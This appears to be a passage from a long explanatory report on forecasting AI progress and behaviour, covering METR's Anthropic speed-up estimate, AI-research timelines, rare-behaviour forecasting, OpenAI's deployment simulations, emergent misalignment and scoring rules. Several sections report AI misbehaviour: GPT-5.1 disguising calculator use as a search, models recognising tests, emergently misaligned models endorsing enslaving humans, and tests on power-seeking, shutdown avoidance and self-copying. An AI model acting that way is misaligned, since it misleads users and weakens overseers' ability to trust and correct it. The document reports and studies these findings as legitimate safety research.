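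The project's later AI Futures Model has the same problem, although its horizons grow with effective compute instead of with the date. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, pointed out that changing a single parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move one of the model's milestones between 2028 and 2050. Any plausible error in METR's measurements would have a much smaller effect.

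The project came to treat this as a serious weakness. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from August, acknowledges that people strongly disagree about superexponential growth and that this leads to vastly different predictions. It adds that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project therefore turned to other measures, mainly coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. It extrapolates the uplift minus one, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2 after one doubling, 3 after two and 5 after three. This avoids the infinite horizon, but the forecaster still has to assume a steady doubling, and companies mostly measure uplift by asking their staff.

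The dates moved in both directions. In January 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had a median of 2027 for artificial general intelligence. He moved it to 2028 in February and to the end of 2029 in August, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The next spring, he moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, partly because METR's new tasks gave a faster trend. He had also reduced the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a constant doubling time, the second change alone brings the date forward by 1.6 doublings, or about six months, and he did not base it on a trend line.

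### What METR found at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, growth should become superexponential for a reason unrelated to what a horizon means. In November 2026 METR published its attempt to measure this speedup at one company, Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR accepted no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and use of AI.

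METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or three times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

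METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can do little to check this because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, as Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

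### A result the model had nearly ruled out

The AI Futures Model already included the feedback from AI to AI research, so METR's estimate could test its forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. One way to get this figure is to take 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%.

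This forecast was made in advance, and on METR's central estimate it was a bad one. The size of the error is uncertain, because the same calculation gives a speed-up due to AI of only about 1.2 with METR's lower figure of 1.3, and 2.4 with its upper figure of three. The model may have failed to predict a large change in AI research, or METR may have overestimated a moderate one.

Lifland and colleagues assumed METR's estimate was roughly right and looked for what was wrong with their own model. They tried changing its parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion, and they called the analysis highly preliminary. Meanwhile, they added several simple extrapolations of when a superhuman AI researcher might arrive, meaning the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. One extrapolates AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing which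 experiments to run.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated futures that match 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight line through research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up per point of the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

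Another method, a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson, puts the milestone in 2027 if AI can keep improving itself through software alone. All the project's forecasters now think it will probably come in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast among them, a 50% chance that it would come before 2029.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them extend data from one company over roughly the same recent months and would all be wrong together if those months were unusual. The earliest date comes from the model that had just failed. Filtering that model keeps only the few simulated futures in which AI's contribution had already grown quickly by November, and most of those go on to grow even faster. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved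 later. They estimated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had put progress on measurable quantities at about 75% of the scenario's pace in July.

Even so, a group with an elaborate structural model notably went back to straight lines when the model broke. The simple methods have few parameters to get wrong, but most leave out any further feedback, so they could underestimate the pace of progress. They could also overestimate it, for reasons that several people raised within weeks.

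### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra worked backwards from the doubled pace to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work to produce it. If training computation and better algorithms each supplied half of the old growth and only algorithms sped up, algorithmic progress would have to triple to double the total. She allows for two to three times, because other shares are reasonable and METR's figure is somewhat uncertain. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times. Researchers would have to work faster still as the easy ideas run out, and Cotra arrives at about ten times. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff gave a similar average, about 12.

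Karthik Tadepalli made a similar calculation but later changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he objects that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a main cause, but not faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would want to give them more of this computing power. According to a model by Greenblatt, doubling it relative to its trend would alone make progress 1.24 times as fast.

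Tadepalli also distrusts the polls. If each researcher worked seven times as fast, and output grows with the square root of headcount, as his figures imply, then each researcher would be worth 49, and Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. He doubts that its staff would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. That corresponds to people working only about 1.3 times as fast, and to overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

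If the two effects multiply, their combined effect is a little under 1.4, which is within METR's range but far from two. The OpenAI figure is probably too low for this purpose, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant and the question measures only the gain since then. The figure also comes from a different company. But the calculation shows how much of the case for a tenfold speed-up depends on people's impressions of their own productivity. Tadepalli thought AI had made one piece of his work five times as fast, and says he might have reported that figure without meaning that all his work had sped up that much.

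### One speed-up at each company

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, suggests an explanation that requires no feedback from AI: Anthropic may have started large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI. Epoch AI's index shows that progress at the leading edge of AI became about twice as fast in 2024. That speed-up occurred at OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace didn't change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. On this reading, each company had one speed-up of about the same size, with a steady pace before and after. Nobody credited the first speed-up to AI doing research, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

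Others doubt that Anthropic's scores show a steady new pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change in slope. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried other lines on METR's chart and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit well. All three readings fit at least the public data, but for the following year they imply one, 1.63 and 1.9 years' worth of progress at the old pace.

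Estimates made before METR's report do not clearly favour either side. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so METR's figure surprised a well-informed forecaster who takes feedback seriously. But six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5.

### A steady index at Google DeepMind

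Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

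A few weeks later, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains, in an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index rising at the old rate. The situation may also have changed between the two statements, and an executive's remark in an interview is less precise evidence than an index.

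Tadepalli thinks Google's results count against AI-driven growth more generally. Google's public models had been far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI six months earlier, but by November they were competitive, even though Google's figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If better internal AI were already determining which company leads, the company with less of it should have fallen further behind. However, Google could have caught up by using its enormous computing resources.

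The rival accounts of Anthropic's speed-up make different predictions for 2027. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's index should keep rising along its new, steeper line. If AI is causing most of the speed-up, the line should keep getting steeper, because each model helps to build the next one faster. If the estimate for horizons also applies here, that difference would take about a year of new models to detect, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher before the end of 2027.

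## Can statistics forecast new behaviour, not just scores?

Even when forecasters extend the right curve, they learn only what the next AI system will score. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search. Nobody had measured this in earlier models, so there was no trend to extend.

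Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a model's average error falls predictably as developers add computation and data, but that nobody can tell beforehand which specific abilities it will have or what it will do with a particular input. They compared this to weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a single day. One of their examples was the sudden jump in GPT-3's ability to add numbers.

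Later work weakened the claim about abilities, since strict scoring explains many of the sudden jumps and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rates on programming problems fairly well. The claim about behaviour doesn't depend on scoring. People can type anything into a language model, so even its developer discovers some behaviours only when a user triggers them. The makers of AI Dungeon, a video game, trained GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject.

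### What a clean test guarantees

Suppose testers give a model 3,000 requests, picked at random from real use, and it misbehaves on none of them. If the true rate of misbehaviour were one in 1,000, there would be only a 5% chance of this result, so the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But applying that conclusion to later use assumes that each kind of request will turn up as often as before and that the model will respond to it in the same way.

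Now suppose the model misbehaves on 1% of long coding jobs and never on anything else. If one request in 1,000 is a long coding job, the test will include about three of them and will almost certainly find nothing. If coding agents then become popular and the share rises to one in ten, misbehaviour becomes 100 times as common, although the model is the same. A new model can also misbehave on long coding jobs at a rate other than 1%, and testing the old model doesn't limit how different that rate can be.

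An increase in volume alone can also cause trouble. At a million requests a day, a failure rate just under one in 1,000 means almost 1,000 failures a day.

### More requests to the same model

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied how the risk of unwanted behaviour changes with the number of queries (single requests to the model). They estimated the probability that each query would produce the behaviour, rather than just recording whether it did. A query that causes trouble one time in 500 usually looks harmless in a single test. They then measured how the highest probabilities in a sample of queries rise as the sample grows.

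They relied on extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed the one called the Gumbel, which here leads to

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *An*^(−*k*),

where *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, and *A* and *k* are fitted numbers. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rates, with the number of queries in place of computation. In the invented example below, −ln *Q* halves whenever the number of queries grows tenfold.

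| Number of queries | −ln *Q* | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

A tester who tried each of the first thousand queries once would probably see nothing wrong.

In the main test, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely Claude models were to reveal dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They fitted the formula to the ten highest probabilities among 100 to 1,000 queries, then used it to predict the highest among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to the whole sample. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts,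 the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

The direction of the errors matters too, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

They also tested multiple-choice questions in which Claude could choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. When no prompt in the small sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of the worst case was off by 14 percentage points on average, a modest improvement over the simpler method's 18.

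Jones and colleagues made all these forecasts for a model they could already sample and for behaviours they had named beforehand. They generated the test queries and the later ones in the same way. They say they did not study changes in the kind of query, and that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Their result is good evidence that forecasters can extrapolate from a small sample to heavy use, but it isn't evidence about what happens when the use or the model changes.

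### The same model on unfamiliar tasks

A developer may also want to know how a model will handle tasks that nobody has given it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates questions from 0 to "5 or above" on each of 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding what other people believe. A language model applied the rating rules to 16,108 questions covering 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, and people checked a sample of its ratings.

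Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model's ability in logical reasoning is 2 and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, and the ratings suggest why. To make predictions, they trained a small statistical program for each model that used the 18 ratings plus one for how hard the answer is to guess.

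They compared this program with two others that worked from the text of the question. One used word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a version of the language model LLaMA they had trained for this task. The table shows the probability that each program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.50, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question.

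| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks the ratings did no better than LLaMA, though the program using them took four seconds to train on a laptop chip, while LLaMA took 300 hours on a graphics processor. On unfamiliar benchmarks the ratings did clearly better than the other two programs, perhaps because those programs had learned features of the wording that did not carry over.

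The forecasts got worse mainly for the newest kind of model. From familiar tasks to unfamiliar benchmarks, forecast accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to a question set that had too few very hard questions and lacked some combinations of demands. More varied questions might fix this, but forecasting newer models would then require even harder ones.

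Each forecast was for a model that had already answered thousands of questions, so using this method on a new model means running that model on the questions first. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* gives an idea of how much a new model's own results help. It predicted DeepSeek-R1's benchmark scores using models released earlier. The typical error was 12 points when one of R1's own scores was included, and under 4 when ten were.

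### A new model before its release

A developer can test a newly trained model on requests that users sent to the previous one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted the old model's last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The requests therefore stay almost the same while the model changes.

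The forecasts for GPT-5.4 came close to a proper advance test. The team fixed them before looking at the rates in real use, but they included a correction to the method made after the model's release. The team also made forecasts in hindsight for earlier releases. Across these releases, the typical error was a factor of 1.5. When a misbehaviour's rate changed by at least that much, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts, counting only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods could forecast. Across all 20 kinds, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

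The simulation found it harder to beat a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that the simulation would do better overall, but the data did not support it. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Repeating the last value works well when little changes, as it did for short steps in benchmark scores, but safety teams care most about the changes.

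The largest error was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. So changes in what users asked caused fairly little of the error, at least between releases in the same series. They warn against assuming the same for a model that can do something quite new, because people would start using it differently.

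They also searched the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. In hindsight, the search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is the closest any of these methods comes to anticipating an unlisted behaviour. But it is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour, and it comes from observing the finished model. The method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one message in 200,000.

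Using real conversations also reduces the risk that the model behaves well only because it recognises a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all conventional tests. By September 2026, OpenAI was also applying the method to coding agents. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in its earlier model Sol.

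### A result that experts did not expect

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on the narrow task of writing code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley's team discovered it by accident.

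*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also calls the result highly unexpected, citing a survey taken before publication.

The survey tested expert judgement, so it isn't direct evidence against statistical forecasting. But the statistical methods above would not have predicted the result before training either. Nobody had a record of earlier cases to extrapolate from. Jones's method needs samples from the finished model, and Zhou's scales measure whether a model can answer a question, not whether it will turn malicious. OpenAI's simulation might have detected the problem, but only after somebody trained the model.

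People who prefer to reason from causes did not foresee it either, though they now have an explanation. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn to misbehave on the narrow task alone, but that general misbehaviour fits the training data with less error and is less affected by small changes to the model. To get the narrow version, they had to add a penalty for drifting away from the original model's answers. This explanation might help predict the next case, but they devised it after seeing the first.

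Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor features of the training data. A few examples of good behaviour seemed to correct the models almost at once, but the apparent recovery was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field needs stronger evidence, reports misaligned answers even after training on harmless data. A model trained on aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 5.9% of its coherent replies, compared with 4.0% in another team's experiment with deliberately bad code. Either harmless data can cause real misalignment, or the usual measure also counts something other than misalignment.

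A forecaster needs to know which of these is true, because a forecast of a badly measured quantity is hard to grade. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed, and recommends measuring eight behaviours separately.

### Forecasts made before the training

Now that researchers know about emergent misalignment, they can try to forecast further cases. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of more than 5,000 questions for this. For each question, the forecaster predicts whether training a particular model on a particular set of examples will noticeably increase one of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery. The starting model already exists, but the forecaster answers before it has been trained on those examples.

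Their best method combines four numbers. Two are how often that misbehaviour appeared in earlier experiments and how often the untrained model already shows it. An AI system reads the examples and supplies the other two, which rate how consistently the examples encourage that misbehaviour and how strongly they encourage misbehaviour in general. Chen and colleagues weighted the four with logistic regression because more flexible methods did worse at extrapolating to stronger models.

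To test the method, they held out the five most capable of their 17 models, along with some of the training data, so that both were new to the forecaster. On the measure used in the table above, the method scored 0.80, while leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. It also beat a method that was given data on how weaker models behaved after training on the same data.

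The method's advantage over knowing the base rate is smaller. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always answering 22% would give a mean squared error of about 0.17. The method's error was 0.134, about a fifth lower. When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked the cases almost as well as the method did, but its probabilities were so far off that its error was 0.206, worse than always answering 22%.

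Predicting the size of a change seems harder than predicting its direction. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) forecasts unintended behaviour before training, using the inner workings of the original model. In one test it predicted that the behaviour would appear 23% of the time, and the actual rate was 63%. The method still gave a warning, whereas searching the training data for suspicious words or meanings had predicted a rate of zero.

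Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions and trained on only 1,000 examples at a time. They did not test reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from ordinary training data, models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

Their forecasts also cover only misbehaviours that somebody has already named. They suggest leaving some of the 16 out when building the forecaster, then checking whether it still flags the data that causes them. The rating for misbehaviour in general might make this possible, since it had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of different misbehaviours that appeared after training.

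## How a forecasting track record should be judged

Chen and colleagues graded their forecasts of misbehaviour by mean squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score when applied to probabilities. A forecaster who gives an event the probability *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

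Suppose a forecaster believes that the next AI system has a 70% chance of passing some test. If she reports *p*, she expects a score of

0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*²,

which is lowest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.7. Reporting 100% to look decisive raises it to 0.30. A formula that gives people their best expected score only when they state what they believe is a strictly proper scoring rule. Some natural-looking rules fail this test. If she earned points equal to the probability she had given to whatever happened, she would expect 0.58 points for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, people still commonly use this rule.

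The logarithmic score is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Developers use the same formula to measure a language model's error on each token. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists both this score and the Brier score as strictly proper, but the logarithmic score penalizes a confident miss much more heavily. Suppose nine of ten events happen. A cautious forecaster who said 75% each time has an average Brier score of 0.113, and a bold one who said 99.9% does slightly better, at 0.100. On the logarithmic score, the cautious forecaster does much better, at 0.40 against 0.69, because the penalty for the bold one's single miss is so large. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) makes the general point that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters in different orders.

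Forecasters also check calibration: events they call 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is a poor guide to skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which ones are more likely to be chosen. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated but much more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, favours the second forecaster, with 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the first.

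The Brier score also has a weakness, because it can give too little credit for predicting rare events. In another of their examples, half the questions are toss-ups and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but guesses at the toss-ups scores about 0.125. One who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but is moderately good at the toss-ups scores about 0.10, and lower scores are better. Someone who wants warning of an AI disaster should probably prefer the first forecaster.

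### An Olympiad gold at 8% or 16%

During their debate in late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that would be settled within a few years. They found one in whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later recorded as 16%.

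Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to be able to win gold, under the contest's time limits, at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky's earlier wording was looser and required only that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's 8% referred to the stricter version, as he explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Early in the conversation, before looking at the problems and medal thresholds, he had given the looser version less than 4%. Grading him on that early figure would make the result count at least twice as heavily against him.

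In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison (2025) quotes the conditions in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. The prediction market settled on yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

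| | Christiano (8%) | Yudkowsky (16%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Logarithmic score | 2.53 | 1.83 |
| Brier score if no AI had won gold | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| Logarithmic score if no AI had won gold | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Yudkowsky did better, but both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would have scored by saying 50%. The first people to bet on the market also did better than either of them. One early bettor recalls pushing the market's probability down from 58% to 40%, and a forecast of 40% would have scored 0.36.

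The usual way to weigh the result as evidence is to divide one forecaster's probability for it by the other's. Yudkowsky had called the event twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who trusted both equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano had agreed to this in advance, writing that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit (a factor of two) if an AI won gold, and that he himself would earn an eighth of a bit if none did.

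Even two to one may overstate the evidence from this bet. A commenter objected that neither man had put much effort into the question, and proposed a factor of 1.05 instead. Christiano largely accepted the objection, since the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them rather than their whole views of AI. He had also said that the result would show little about extrapolation, because there was practically no trend to extrapolate. Nor would it show much about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. He did expect to learn something about AI itself, and wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, which is again an update of roughly two to one.

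Such small differences take many questions to detect. If events like this one happen 16% of the time, it would take about 87 independent questions before you could expect the evidence to favour a forecast of 16% over one of 8% by 20 to one. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends doing this kind of calculation before looking at any results, to check whether the expected data could tell two forecasts apart.

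### Many questions, few tests

A survey can ask 87 questions about AI in one year, but the answers won't be independent. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten benchmarks a 90% chance of passing some threshold, another gives each 50%, and all ten pass. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that logarithmic scores add across independent events. If these events were independent, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to one. If all ten depended on whether a single new training method worked, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by only 1.8 to one, the same as from one question.

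Real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. When the scores on any two of *n* questions have a correlation of *r*, the average score is as uncertain as one from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 questions count as about two. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 questions count as about four and 100 as fewer than five. Adding benchmarks to a survey therefore soon stops helping if an unexpectedly good generation of models would raise the scores on all of them.

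Correlation also makes contest winners look better than they are. Suppose ten answers all depend on whether AI progress speeds up this year, which has a 50% chance. Someone who says 50% to every question scores 0.25 either way (lower is better). Someone who bets on a speed-up by saying 90% to every question scores either 0.01 or 0.81. That averages 0.41, which is much worse, but if some contestants bet on a speed-up and others against it, one of them will win. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted arranging his answers to maximise his chance of coming first.

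They suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single surprise decides the result. For AI, such testing takes years. A forecaster who expected rapid progress and did well in 2025 and 2026 may have understood something about AI progress, or may simply expect rapid progress every year.

### Accuracy compared with what

A good score is also weak evidence for a method until someone compares it with a simpler method's score. Suppose that 17 of 20 AI trends continue for another year. A forecaster who gives every trend an 85% chance of continuing gets a Brier score of 0.1275 without knowing anything about the individual trends. A rival with an elaborate structural model scores 0.12. The model's error is 52% lower than a coin flip's, but only 6% lower than that of the forecaster who said 85% every time.

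Forecasters call this percentage a skill score. It isn't a proper scoring rule, as *Forecasting* points out, so it is safer for summarising results than for awarding prizes.

The baseline has to be fixed in advance too. At the start of 2026, METR's figures gave one trend for the whole record and a steeper one for the years since 2023. Someone who chooses between them afterwards can make almost any forecast look skilful. A baseline for probability forecasts also needs a range, which Farmer and Lafond's error formula can supply.

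Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their scores by answering easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) deals with this by comparing each forecaster only with others who answered the same question. Scores are also hard to compare between subjects. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis in which the forecasting site Metaculus scored worse on some AI questions than on its questions in general. The forecasters may have understood AI less well, or the AI questions may have been harder. Metaculus says that the best set of questions for judging a record is still an open problem.

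### Vague claims and lucky forecasters

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a May 2022 essay, describes a pundit who keeps warning of a recession without saying when it will come, then takes credit whenever the market falls. By the essay's criteria, a track record counts only if the forecasts were recorded beforehand, stated probabilities, were clear enough for people to agree on the outcome, and were numerous enough to rule out a fluke.

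The essay mainly criticizes Yudkowsky, who has said that events since his 2008 debate on AI with the economist Robin Hanson have supported his views more than Hanson's. The essay calls this a judgment made in hindsight, and others dispute who won. Yudkowsky says he avoids naming years because he thinks it is harmful and fears his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. The essay replies that practice improves stated probabilities and he can't know how good his intuitions are without testing them.

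Even a long run of clear successes can be luck if people notice the forecaster because of that run. If 1,024 people each make ten even-odds guesses, on average one of them will get all ten right by chance, and newspapers will interview that person.

Critics also select their examples. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, another 2022 essay, collects forecasts that Yudkowsky seems to have got wrong. Its author later explained that he chose them after reading old papers and mailing lists and forming the impression that the record was worse than he had thought. Examples chosen this way can show that someone makes mistakes, but not how often.

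### Deadlines and most likely years

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, makes roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. It graded 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if partial hits get no credit, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they get full credit. For the 2025 predictions alone, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses, the rate ranges from 20% with no credit for partial hits to 70% with full credit.

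The forecasters grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of those they marked partly correct. They also reject a coin flip as the baseline, because they mostly predict specific events that are unlikely in any given year.

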